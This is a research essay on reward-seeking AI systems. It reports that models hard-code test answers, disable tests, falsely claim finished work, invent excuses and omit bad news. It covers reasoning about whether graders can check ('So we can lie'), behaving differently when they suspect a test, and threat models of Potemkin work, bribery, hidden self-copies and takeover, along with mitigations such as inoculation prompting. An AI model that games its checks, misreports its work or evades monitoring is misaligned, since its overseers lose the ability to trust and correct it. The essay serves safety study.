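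A model's silence about what influenced its answer is even weaker evidence of concealment. In another experiment in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, the prompts for multiple-choice questions included grading code that revealed the expected answer. The model acknowledged the code in its written reasoning in essentially none of the cases where it changed its answer to match. Yet the same model often labeled its special cases openly in programming tasks. Anthropic notes that leaving out such an influence doesn't make a model deceptive.

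A confession doesn't rule out reward-seeking either. When Greenblatt asked, Claude Opus 4.5 typically admitted that it had left work unfinished. It might have done so out of habit or an honest misunderstanding, but a reward-seeker could make the same admission if it treated the question as a new task that rewarded honesty. If developers had separately rewarded the model for reporting its own mistakes, a reward-seeker could special-case the tests to earn one reward and then admit it to earn another.

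The same code can therefore come from a well-meaning system, a system acting out of habit or a reward-seeker. Giving two copies of a model different beliefs about the grader could also help tell these apart. The task would be one where a general solution was likely to fail a test but a program that stored the expected answers would pass. Both copies would know that the developer needed the program to work on any input, but only one would believe that the grader read the code and rejected stored answers. If that copy didn't store the answers and the other did, that would point to reward-seeking.

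## How does behavior change when the AI thinks nobody is grading it?

A pure reward-seeker wants only its reward, so its work should serve its principal when the grader is present, accurate and beyond its control. When the grader is absent, its behavior is surprisingly hard to predict because, unlike a student who stops working when the teacher leaves the room, it has nothing else it would rather do.

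### When there is no reward to win

If the manager's agent were certain that nobody would ever look at its summary of the safety audit, its desire for reward would give it no reason to be careful or careless. In practice, it probably couldn't be certain. Suppose it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the job is a training exercise in which a careful summary earns one point and a careless one earns nothing. Being careful then earns 0.001 points more on average. The choice doesn't affect its reward in the other 999 cases, so even this small advantage would lead the agent to work as if a grader were present. Mallen of Redwood Research found this outcome quite plausible. The manager might still not get what she needs, because the agent would be trying to please an imagined grader. If the graders in training looked mostly at first pages, it would still neglect page four.

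This argument also assumes that the agent wants nothing except reward. Suppose it also has a slight preference for finishing early, worth 0.01 points. In training, where careful work reliably earned a full point, that preference would rarely have changed what it did. But once the agent is almost sure that nobody is grading, it expects careful work to earn only 0.001 points, so it will write the careless summary and finish early.

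An AI that thinks nobody is grading it may instead act out of habit. After writing thousands of careful summaries, it may write another without considering who will read it, and it may also keep adding whatever padding its old graders liked. If it works for months without feedback, reading its own notes and those of other copies, its habits and motives might also gradually change, with no grader to correct them.

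### A shortcut that might go unnoticed

A grader that sometimes misses things is more common than no grader at all, and it makes a reward-seeker's incentives clearer. In a made-up example, an AI can either attempt a task honestly or take a shortcut, such as making up a result. Honest work succeeds with probability q, earning a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The shortcut earns 1 if it goes undetected, but the AI loses c if it is detected, which the AI believes will happen with probability p.

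The expected reward for honest work is q. For the shortcut, it is (1 − p) − pc, which equals 1 − p(1 + c). The shortcut therefore pays when

p < (1 − q)/(1 + c)

| Chance that honest work succeeds (q) | Shortcut pays below this p, if c = 1 | Shortcut pays below this p, if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

If the AI puts the chance of detection at 0.3 and c is 1, the shortcut is worth 0.4. The AI will therefore do the work honestly when that has a 60% chance of success, and take the shortcut when it has a 10% chance. It looks honest on the easier task and dishonest on the harder one, even though its aim and its beliefs about oversight are the same in both cases.

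Long tasks can be hard simply because they give the AI more chances to fail. If a job has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 36% of the time. With c at 1, the threshold is 0.025 for a single step and about 0.32 for the whole job.

The illustration leaves out the option of admitting failure. If admitting failure earned 0.5, the shortcut on the hardest task would have to beat 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the threshold would fall from 0.45 to 0.25. This may partly explain why the models Zhong and colleagues tested on impossible coding tasks cheated less when they could ask for human help.

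A reward-seeking AI should be most tempted to cheat when it expects somebody to score its work without checking closely for cheating. A low chance of being caught makes cheating attractive only if the work will still be rewarded. If the AI expects no score, a made-up result earns no more than an honest one.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models write down their guesses about who might be checking. In a March 2026 study published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya called this kind of reasoning metagaming. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task it was given. It can do this without believing it is in a test, for example by following an instruction because a monitor might catch it doing otherwise.

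In two tests, a late training version of o3 estimated something like p in its reasoning. In the first, it was told not to use code for its calculations. It wondered whether anyone could know, reasoned that "they will see I executed code", and decided to comply. In the second, it answered a private survey that would determine its upgrades, then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that could refuse the upgrades. It wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie," but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

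The researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of that kind. On capabilities tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

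The incentives in a test also mattered. When the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, it thought about the evaluation more and more as training went on. They saw no significant increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

More metagaming did not necessarily lead to more misconduct. On the survey test, the model misbehaved about as often at the end of the training run as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but they warn that a model has to be able to metagame before it can get around monitoring or training.

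OpenAI then gave o3 safety training, which had very different effects on different tests.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |

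The result for the falsified log may be a success, but the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They point out that a model could pass safety training by working out what the training rewards. If it guesses wrong, revising the guess may be easier than learning the motive its developers intended.

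Metagaming seems to be rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled model turns in ChatGPT. The rates come from different models, so they aren't comparable. Both cover only reasoning the models wrote down, so they may be too low.

Even a low rate doesn't show what a model would do if it concluded that nobody was watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working with sensitive data, which might infer that the company therefore keeps fewer logs of its actions. If its good behavior depended on monitoring, it might then misbehave, even if it was wrong about the logs. Developers could also make the problem worse by turning each case they catch into a new test and improving the model's score on it, because the model could learn to judge more accurately where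 they are looking.

What counts as metagaming is partly a matter of opinion. nostalgebraist, the LessWrong writer who distinguished reflexes from reward-pursuit, objected that a model receives only text and can't determine from it what the person who wrote it considers part of the task. One programmer might want a model to ignore how its work will be marked, while another might expect it to take that into account. Schoen agreed that the concept was loose and could be improved. The objection is a good reason not to read much into small differences in the rates. It applies less to the survey example, where the model was considering a lie and whether anyone would notice.

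### When the model suspects a test

A model that mentions a test might have behaved the same way without that thought. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, describes how Schoen and colleagues checked this with OpenAI. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed a model's recognition of a test from its reasoning, and less common when they inserted such recognition from another transcript. So the belief that it was being tested caused some but not all of the model's good behavior, though the model may have still suspected a test after the researchers removed the words.

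Some of the team's training against misconduct at least doubled how often the model mentioned being in a test, even though the researchers had removed examples that mentioned tests from the training data. Hobbhahn also describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

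A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to an environment built to tempt models into cheating, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 is better than Fable 5.1 at recognizing when somebody is looking for cheating, but not necessarily more honest.

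A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents in safety evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

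*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. A reward-seeker would behave this way, since it would give each test the answer that passes. The pattern alone doesn't prove that motive, because a request that looks harmless could make a model both more willing to comply and more likely to treat the request as a test of ability.

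Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Agents have also taken harmful actions against real people outside the bounds of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

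Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

UK AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that help monitors catch misconduct are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster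 than the researchers had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes what the models do. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of its behavioral audits, using tools for reading a model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the investigator found evidence linking the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% figure doesn't show whether Mythos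 5.2 behaves better or worse in ordinary use than in the audits.

### Graded tasks and ordinary use

In mid-2026, nostalgebraist argued that models cheat in tasks that look graded and mostly behave well the rest of the time. If models behaved well because they suspected a test, we would expect nearly the opposite, with worse behavior in ordinary use.

He was puzzled that he could not recall seeing GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, even though he used it nearly every day. METR had caught the model cheating so often that METR couldn't measure its abilities, and a model that treated every job this way would be almost useless. Much of his work was conversation about software design, where there was no answer key to find. But a model that took every conversation for a test could still have wasted hours looking for one, and Sol didn't. When he asked it to write code, it did so without tampering with the tests.

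He thinks this happens because models have learned to recognize graded episodes, which resemble training and benchmark exercises, and pursue the score only in those episodes. He compares this to a person who learned exam tricks at school and doesn't try them on her manager, but would use them again in another exam. Sol had become very good at software design, presumably in part through training on graded tasks, and it applied that skill to his work without cheating.

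He had also noticed that adding a score could bring the bad behavior back. When he asked Claude models to raise a number, they got "tunnel vision" and found solutions that scored well but missed the point. When he gave them the same criteria as guidance, without a score, the results were much closer to what he wanted. He calls these experiences anecdotal and his explanation a hypothesis that somebody should test.

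This behavior would partly fit a reward-seeker. Such a system gains from a shortcut only if there is a score to win, so it should cheat more in tasks that look graded. But its desire for reward doesn't explain why it does good work when it expects no score. It might be acting out of habit, it might care about the user in those settings, or it might be trying to satisfy another grader that is harder to fool.

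Schoen, who had also worked on the experiments with o3's promises, thought nostalgebraist relied too much on his own experience. Other people had found that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, and nobody was claiming that they always do. Schoen also doubted that Sol's skill at software design had carried over from tasks with automatic scores. Companies commonly have one model grade another's work against detailed written criteria, so Sol may have learned both good design and good behavior from graded tasks.

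nostalgebraist accepted that models might well cheat regularly in everyday coding, but maintained that their behavior depends on the context. Schoen's own observations of the late o3 checkpoint also suggest that context matters. It was often preoccupied with graders even when fixing ordinary bugs, but hardly mentioned them in some other settings, including very simple coding tasks and single-turn chat. The two still disagree about how much of ordinary use resembles a graded task to the model, and their exchange didn't produce an agreed way of measuring it.

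Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. nostalgebraist would predict a difference in this direction, but the models may not have been chasing a score at the expense of safety. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's objective, so those models may have been trying to pass a test of something else.

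### Long tasks with nobody checking in

Greenblatt's experience was quite different from nostalgebraist's. In April 2026, he wrote for Redwood Research that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 frequently misbehaved in his own projects, many of which ran for a long time without human help. On some sets of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

Much of this misconduct was leaving out bad news. Greenblatt once had an AI set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed with error messages, but the AI reported that the job was done. Another time, several AIs worked separately on improving a number, and one of them cheated blatantly. Greenblatt asked another AI to merge their approaches and describe the differences. It didn't clearly flag the cheating, so he wasted time having it tune the combined result. When he asked about cheating, it immediately said there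 had been some.

He also had trouble getting Opus 4.5 to finish its work. When he gave it a checklist to complete before stopping, it invented time limits to excuse the parts it had skipped. He then let it stop only if it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist, and it sometimes declared this when it wasn't true.

AI reviewers helped, but the misleading write-ups often fooled them. In a few cases, a reviewer missed the kind of cheating it had been told to look for. The AI doing the work also made excuses when a reviewer criticized it, but responded much better when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. This behavior is consistent with caring mostly about human approval, but also with having learned to defer to users.

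Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. He expected similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even experts often disagree about the answer.

Greenblatt and nostalgebraist used the models in very different ways, which may explain why their accounts seem to contradict each other. Greenblatt gave the models large, difficult projects and often left them to work alone, while nostalgebraist discussed his work with them and watched what they did. Greenblatt expects fewer problems when somebody works closely with a model on typical software tasks. One reader of nostalgebraist's post reported that closely supervised sessions went well. But when the reader told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed and came back hours later, it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded answers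 for 10 more.

Task length, difficulty and the frequency of human checks could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Length may matter even at the same difficulty. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Opus 4.5, which could handle far fewer tokens, often stopped just before it reached its limit. Greenblatt considered this somewhat less concerning because Opus 4.5 might have learned that reaching the limit was risky, but it still didn't mention the unfinished parts.

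The earlier illustration shows how a single disposition could produce both accounts. Suppose c is still 1. If nostalgebraist's tasks have a 90% chance of honest success, the threshold is 0.05. The model works honestly if it expects him to notice a shortcut 30% of the time, because 30% is above that threshold. If Greenblatt's tasks have a 20% chance of honest success, the threshold is 0.4. The model cheats if it expects him to notice 10% of the time, because 10% is below that threshold. This holds even if the model thinks both of them are grading it.

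Whether a task *looks* graded might still affect how the AI behaves. Greenblatt saw more cheating on very hard tasks that had no clean automatic score, which seems to be evidence against nostalgebraist's hypothesis. But Greenblatt's setup also included checklists, reviewers and sometimes a number to improve, which could make real work look like a training exercise.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving a model the same job in several versions. Some versions would show it a running score, and others would give it the same criteria as guidance. Within each group, a person would check in every few minutes in some versions and leave the model alone for hours in others. The researchers would vary the difficulty separately. If the score alone made the model cheat more, nostalgebraist would be right that the appearance of grading matters. If cheating depended only on difficulty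 and the frequency of checks, his good experience would be better explained by how he works than by whether the model thinks somebody is grading it.

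## What harm could it do, and what would reduce it?

Most of the misconduct described so far wasted a few hours of somebody's time. The stakes will be higher if companies rely on AI systems for work that nobody can easily check, such as deciding whether the next AI system is safe. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research's Alex Mallen describes four ways systems that seek reward, or something close to it, could contribute to people losing control of AI. He calls the analysis speculative. He also thinks these systems are safer than schemers in several respects, and some of the remedies depend on those differences.

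### Safer than a schemer, up to a point

A developer can give a reward-seeker the maximum reward by changing one number, whereas a schemer that aims for as many paperclips as possible can't get them while people remain in charge. Copies of a reward-seeker also have no common goal, since each seeks reward for its own episode. They therefore have little reason to weaken the safeguards around a later model, which schemers might do.

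Reward-seekers also tend to reveal themselves, because they gain nothing by waiting for a better opportunity in a later episode. Mallen expects developers to notice new kinds of cheating, or a blatant grab for reward when a task is going badly. But he worries that no single incident will be shocking enough to make a company stop, particularly if the misconduct gets worse gradually.

Carlsmith had reached a similar ranking in 2023. He found schemers scarier than reward-seekers, partly because an honest test can expose a reward-seeker more reliably, and partly because a reward-seeker's interest in power ends with the episode. These are reasons to prefer the reward-seeker if flawed training will produce one or the other. But both advantages shrink if episodes get longer and models stop believing what developers tell them.

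### Work that only looks good

Mallen thinks the main near-term danger is "Potemkin work", in which a fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check.

Suppose a company asks an AI to find out whether its next model would ever sabotage the company's code. The AI runs 40 tests, finds no sabotage and writes a clear report with graphs. A reviewer can rerun the tests and confirm that the graphs match the data, but will find it much harder to tell whether these were the tests most likely to catch a saboteur, or whether the AI dropped a line of inquiry that would have taken three weeks and might have produced no results. An AI that wants a good mark will put its effort into what the reviewer can confirm. The company may then release the model with more confidence than it would have had without a report.

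Companies have begun to give AI this kind of work. Anthropic has used automated researchers to look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, and regards the results as an early positive sign. It cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Nothing suggests that those automated researchers were seeking reward, but a reward-seeking system would have an incentive to raise scores on the evaluations and not to point out what they missed.

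Research that makes AI more capable should suffer less than safety research, because researchers can more easily check whether a change has raised a model's scores. Mallen therefore fears AI labor that is good enough to speed up AI development enormously but too sloppy to help much with safety. Someone who expects safety to come mainly from people slowing development down could be less worried, since sloppy AI labor might give them more time.

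Poor safety research wouldn't prove that a model was seeking reward. Training gives little useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check, so a well-meaning model could also be bad at them.

### Larger goals and outside offers

A system that at first seeks only reward may later develop other goals. Redwood worries that one copy could acquire a larger goal and pass it on. Mallen suggests that an unusually ambitious assignment might be enough to produce such a goal. A copy that has hidden a mistake may also need to hide the cover-up, with more to lose from exposure each time. Or a capable system might see clear evidence that nobody is grading it, reconsider its goals, and settle on something nobody predicted.

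Long-term goals would then have an advantage in spreading, because they give a copy a reason to recruit other copies, unlike the goal of scoring well on the current task. Mallen gives the example of a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. This is evidence that strange traits can spread, but not that ambitious goals would, since Grok was adopting an odd persona rather than pursuing a plan.

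The third danger is that a system satisfied by small rewards is also easy to bribe. Another AI or a human adversary could promise it reward for acting against its developers. Mallen thinks the adversary might not have to contact the system. If the system expects whoever ends up in power to reward AIs that helped them, it might start favoring the likely winner now. He considers this plausible but quite uncertain, and it applies only to systems that care about rewards given long after the work is done. Developers could try to train a system to respond only to rewards they administer.

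### Taking the reward by force

Anthropic compares tampering with reward to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. An employee who did that would risk the payroll department noticing and reversing the change. A very capable AI would face the same risk, and could remove it by making sure nobody could take the reward back.

Mallen argues that even an AI with a modest aim, such as a high test score, could have reason to seize control of the world, though he is somewhat skeptical of this himself. If people are unpredictable and the AI is strong enough, taking control may be more reliable than trusting them to keep rewarding it.

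A weaker system might begin by secretly running copies of itself on the company's computers, where nobody monitors them. Those copies would already have broken the rules, so they would have a reason to keep people from finding out. Mallen acknowledges that it's unclear why a copy would help the one that launched it, since a copy that believes nobody is watching also expects no reward. He is also unsure whether an AI capable of taking over would still be a fitness-seeker, since other pressures may have given it larger goals by then.

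### Byrnes's argument that the same rewards produce schemers

The comparison with schemers is not very reassuring if ordinary rewards eventually produce schemers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that almost every kind of reward in use would produce schemers if developers relied on it heavily enough.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. Such a reward can't distinguish a system that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught. Suppose a system has 1,000 chances to break a rule, and its overseer would catch 900 of the violations. The system gains a point for each violation the overseer misses and loses a point for each one the overseer catches. A system that never breaks the rule scores 0, one that always breaks it scores −800, and one that breaks it only in the 100 cases the overseer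 would miss scores 100. Training therefore favors following the rules except when the system can break them without getting caught.

He thinks this leads the system to pursue aims far beyond the task, because a copy that escaped and gathered money and computing power would be useful for nearly any goal. Setting traps wouldn't stop the system from escaping when a real opportunity came, because it would learn only that those particular opportunities were traps.

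One objection is that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it shouldn't teach a system to want anything beyond that period. Byrnes replies that people make plans far longer than any they have been rewarded for, such as his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. Another objection is that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes accepts that good overseers might stop a system from escaping, but claims that it would still want to escape.

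He is writing mainly about future systems that learn in a more brain-like way. He extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text, and he doesn't think that is true of current models. His argument warns about where much heavier reinforcement learning could lead, but it provides little evidence about the models people use today.

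### Why punishment may not remove it

The usual fix for a system that has learned the wrong aim is to add training examples in which the wrong aim and the right one lead to different behavior. For example, one game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. They could fix this by moving the coin, because an agent that still ran right would miss it. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may not work on a reward-seeker, because one that understands its grader will collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so training has nothing to penalize.

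Correcting the grader's mistakes takes away a reward-seeking system's advantage over a well-meaning one, but no training update will remove the reward-seeking.

Safety training may teach a reward-seeking AI only what graders want in one more kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 experiments on covert AI misconduct. In those experiments, safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

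Penalties can also make misconduct harder to see. Suppose a model cheats in 100 cases and its developers catch 80. If they train against those 80, the number they catch may fall to zero, either because the model gave up the methods they can detect, which leaves 20 cases, or because it switched to methods they can't detect, which leaves all 100. Mallen, building on Cotra, describes this as a ratchet. Selecting for a model that cheats throughout training yet looks good on inspection favors systems that can balance the two, such as influence-seekers and schemers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that penalties from imperfect detectors often taught a small model to evade the detectors, though more robust detectors did better.

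Training on good examples can hide misconduct too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, it behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, bad answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total. The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers in the code format were bad, compared with less than 0.4% without that format. These models weren't necessarily reward-seekers, but anyone who tested them only with ordinary questions would have thought the problem was solved.

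This is why METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, and might worry more about a later model that cheated far less. If OpenAI could catch the open cheating, it could probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's written reasoning, since that training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions there. METR says tests before release can't show whether a later model is only better at avoiding detection, unless the testers have deep access to the company's internal systems. A drop in cheating would also be more encouraging if it came after developers fixed their faulty tests than if it came after they penalized whatever their monitors flagged.

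### More accurate grading

Preventing reward-seeking may be easier than removing it later, and improving the grader is the obvious first step. No grader will be perfect, so Mallen suggests focusing that effort on the end of training and on critical areas such as safety research.

More accurate grading also helps with a system that already seeks reward. It brings what the system seeks closer to what its principal wants, though it won't make the system care about the principal. The system should adjust quickly, because it only has to learn what the grader now rewards. If developers have a record of describing their grading truthfully, they might be able to describe the new criteria in the prompt instead of retraining the system.

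Graders are least reliable on the tasks where a mistake matters most. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried using one of Anthropic's own reward models to choose examples of good conduct in ethical dilemmas for training a model. This worked even less well than using a language model to screen out bad conduct. The researchers think the reward model was unreliable at judging how to behave in such dilemmas.

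Developers could wait and grade work by how it turns out. If an AI's grade for a safety report depended on what happened over the following year, the AI would have more reason to do the parts that a reviewer can't check when the report is submitted. But this could also teach the AI to care about distant rewards, which would make it easier for outsiders to bribe.

Developers could also grade the system's reasoning along with its results, using its written thoughts or tools that read its internal activity. This is close to the exception Byrnes allows for, since the reward would no longer depend only on outward behavior. The risk is that a model trained against such a tool learns to produce thoughts that score well, and developers then lose a way of checking on it.

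### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Where developers can't fix the grader, they can change the instructions to match it. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, or even ask for it, and drop these instructions once the model is in use. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 50 grading errors, a well-meaning system with this permission could also take the 50 points, so reward-seeking would no longer score higher. Developers hope the model will learn to cheat when asked and have no reason to cheat in general.

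Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training a small Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test by storing its answer. In some runs, the prompt asked for code that would pass that test and fail on everything else. Models trained with that request later wrote correct programs more often, and special-cased less, than models trained on the same examples without it. With two of the four wordings of the request, the model did better than it had before training, even though every example was a cheat. It had probably still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

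The wording of a training instruction can greatly change how well it works. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less sycophantic later. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In most of the settings tested, the instructions that brought out the most bad behavior before training also gave the best protection, so developers can screen wordings before they train on them.

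Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model finds its own ways to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, two small Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt hinted at it during training. Once the researchers removed the hint, the cheating almost disappeared.

The best-known trial of inoculation prompting on a large model is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's own training environments. In emergent misalignment, narrow misconduct learned in training spreads into different and worse misconduct elsewhere, as happened after GPT-4o learned to write insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced this spread when a model learned to reward hack. However, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway"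 motivation* notes that the inoculated models were still somewhat misaligned and still cheated after training.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Both models still cheated on a large share of the company's impossible coding problems, though this doesn't show how much they would have cheated without the method.

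One weakness is that the permission can become a trigger for misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. The model then behaved well on unrelated questions, but when the researchers put the same prompt back, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when the model had trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the problem may be smaller there. In some of the researchers' other experiments, even instructions with the opposite meaning brought the misconduct back.

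Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from triggering the bad behavior. They replaced the English request with an invented token that no user can type, and deleted the token before the model went into use. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English request made one model give misaligned answers 32% of the time after standard inoculation and 0.1% of the time after their method. Their method also worked on examples of reward hacking but failed on sycophancy. It hides the behavior without removing it, and an automated search with access to the model's weights could bring much of it back in two of the three models they tested.

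Inoculation prompting is meant to let a model learn skills from flawed training without taking on the motives that go with them. Mallen worries instead that a model that understands this has learned that motives can be protected from training, which is also how a schemer would reason. He still considers the method promising, but suggests adding some training without the permission, on tasks where developers trust the grader, so that they don't rely entirely on how the model behaves once the permission is gone.

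### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to give a model better motives before reinforcement learning puts pressure on those motives. Kutasov and colleagues studied this by training versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data. They then measured how often each version misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

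| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model examples of good conduct did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Explanations helped much more. The advice data was the most efficient, although it consisted of ordinary conversations in which the person, not the AI, had to make the decision. Its quality came largely from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

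Training on the advice data also improved behavior in a broader audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did less to improve behavior outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. We would expect this if training on dilemmas like those in a test mostly teaches a model to pass that test.

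The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used environments meant to make the model harmless. Environments that reward cheating would be a much harsher test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack there. Even if a model starts with good reasons to be honest, training can still reward it for ignoring them. Teaching reasons may make a model more likely to start with good motives, but developers would still need to fix the rewards or use something like inoculation prompting to preserve those motives.

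### Giving it what it wants

A more unusual idea is to give the system the reward it seeks. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which of a model's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, then satisfy them as long as the model isn't caught undermining the developers' control. A reward-seeker would get a high score on every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

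Promising a system high reward for behaving safely makes rebellion less attractive. Suppose a system expects honest work to earn an average reward of 0.4, and has a 50% chance of seizing control and giving itself a reward of 1. If it gets nothing when it fails, the attempt is worth 0.5, so it tries. Now suppose the developers promise at least 0.9 for any task on which it behaves safely. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that they will keep the promise, and that it will otherwise get nothing, cooperating is worth at least 0.855, so rebelling makes sense only if its chance of success is above 85.5%. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, cooperating could be worth as little as 0.45, and it might still rebel.

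The work might also improve. If the manager's AI agent already has full marks for its summary of the safety audit, it gains nothing by polishing the page she checks. If it also cares about her even slightly, that concern can then determine what it does, and it may include a paragraph about the failed valves on page four.

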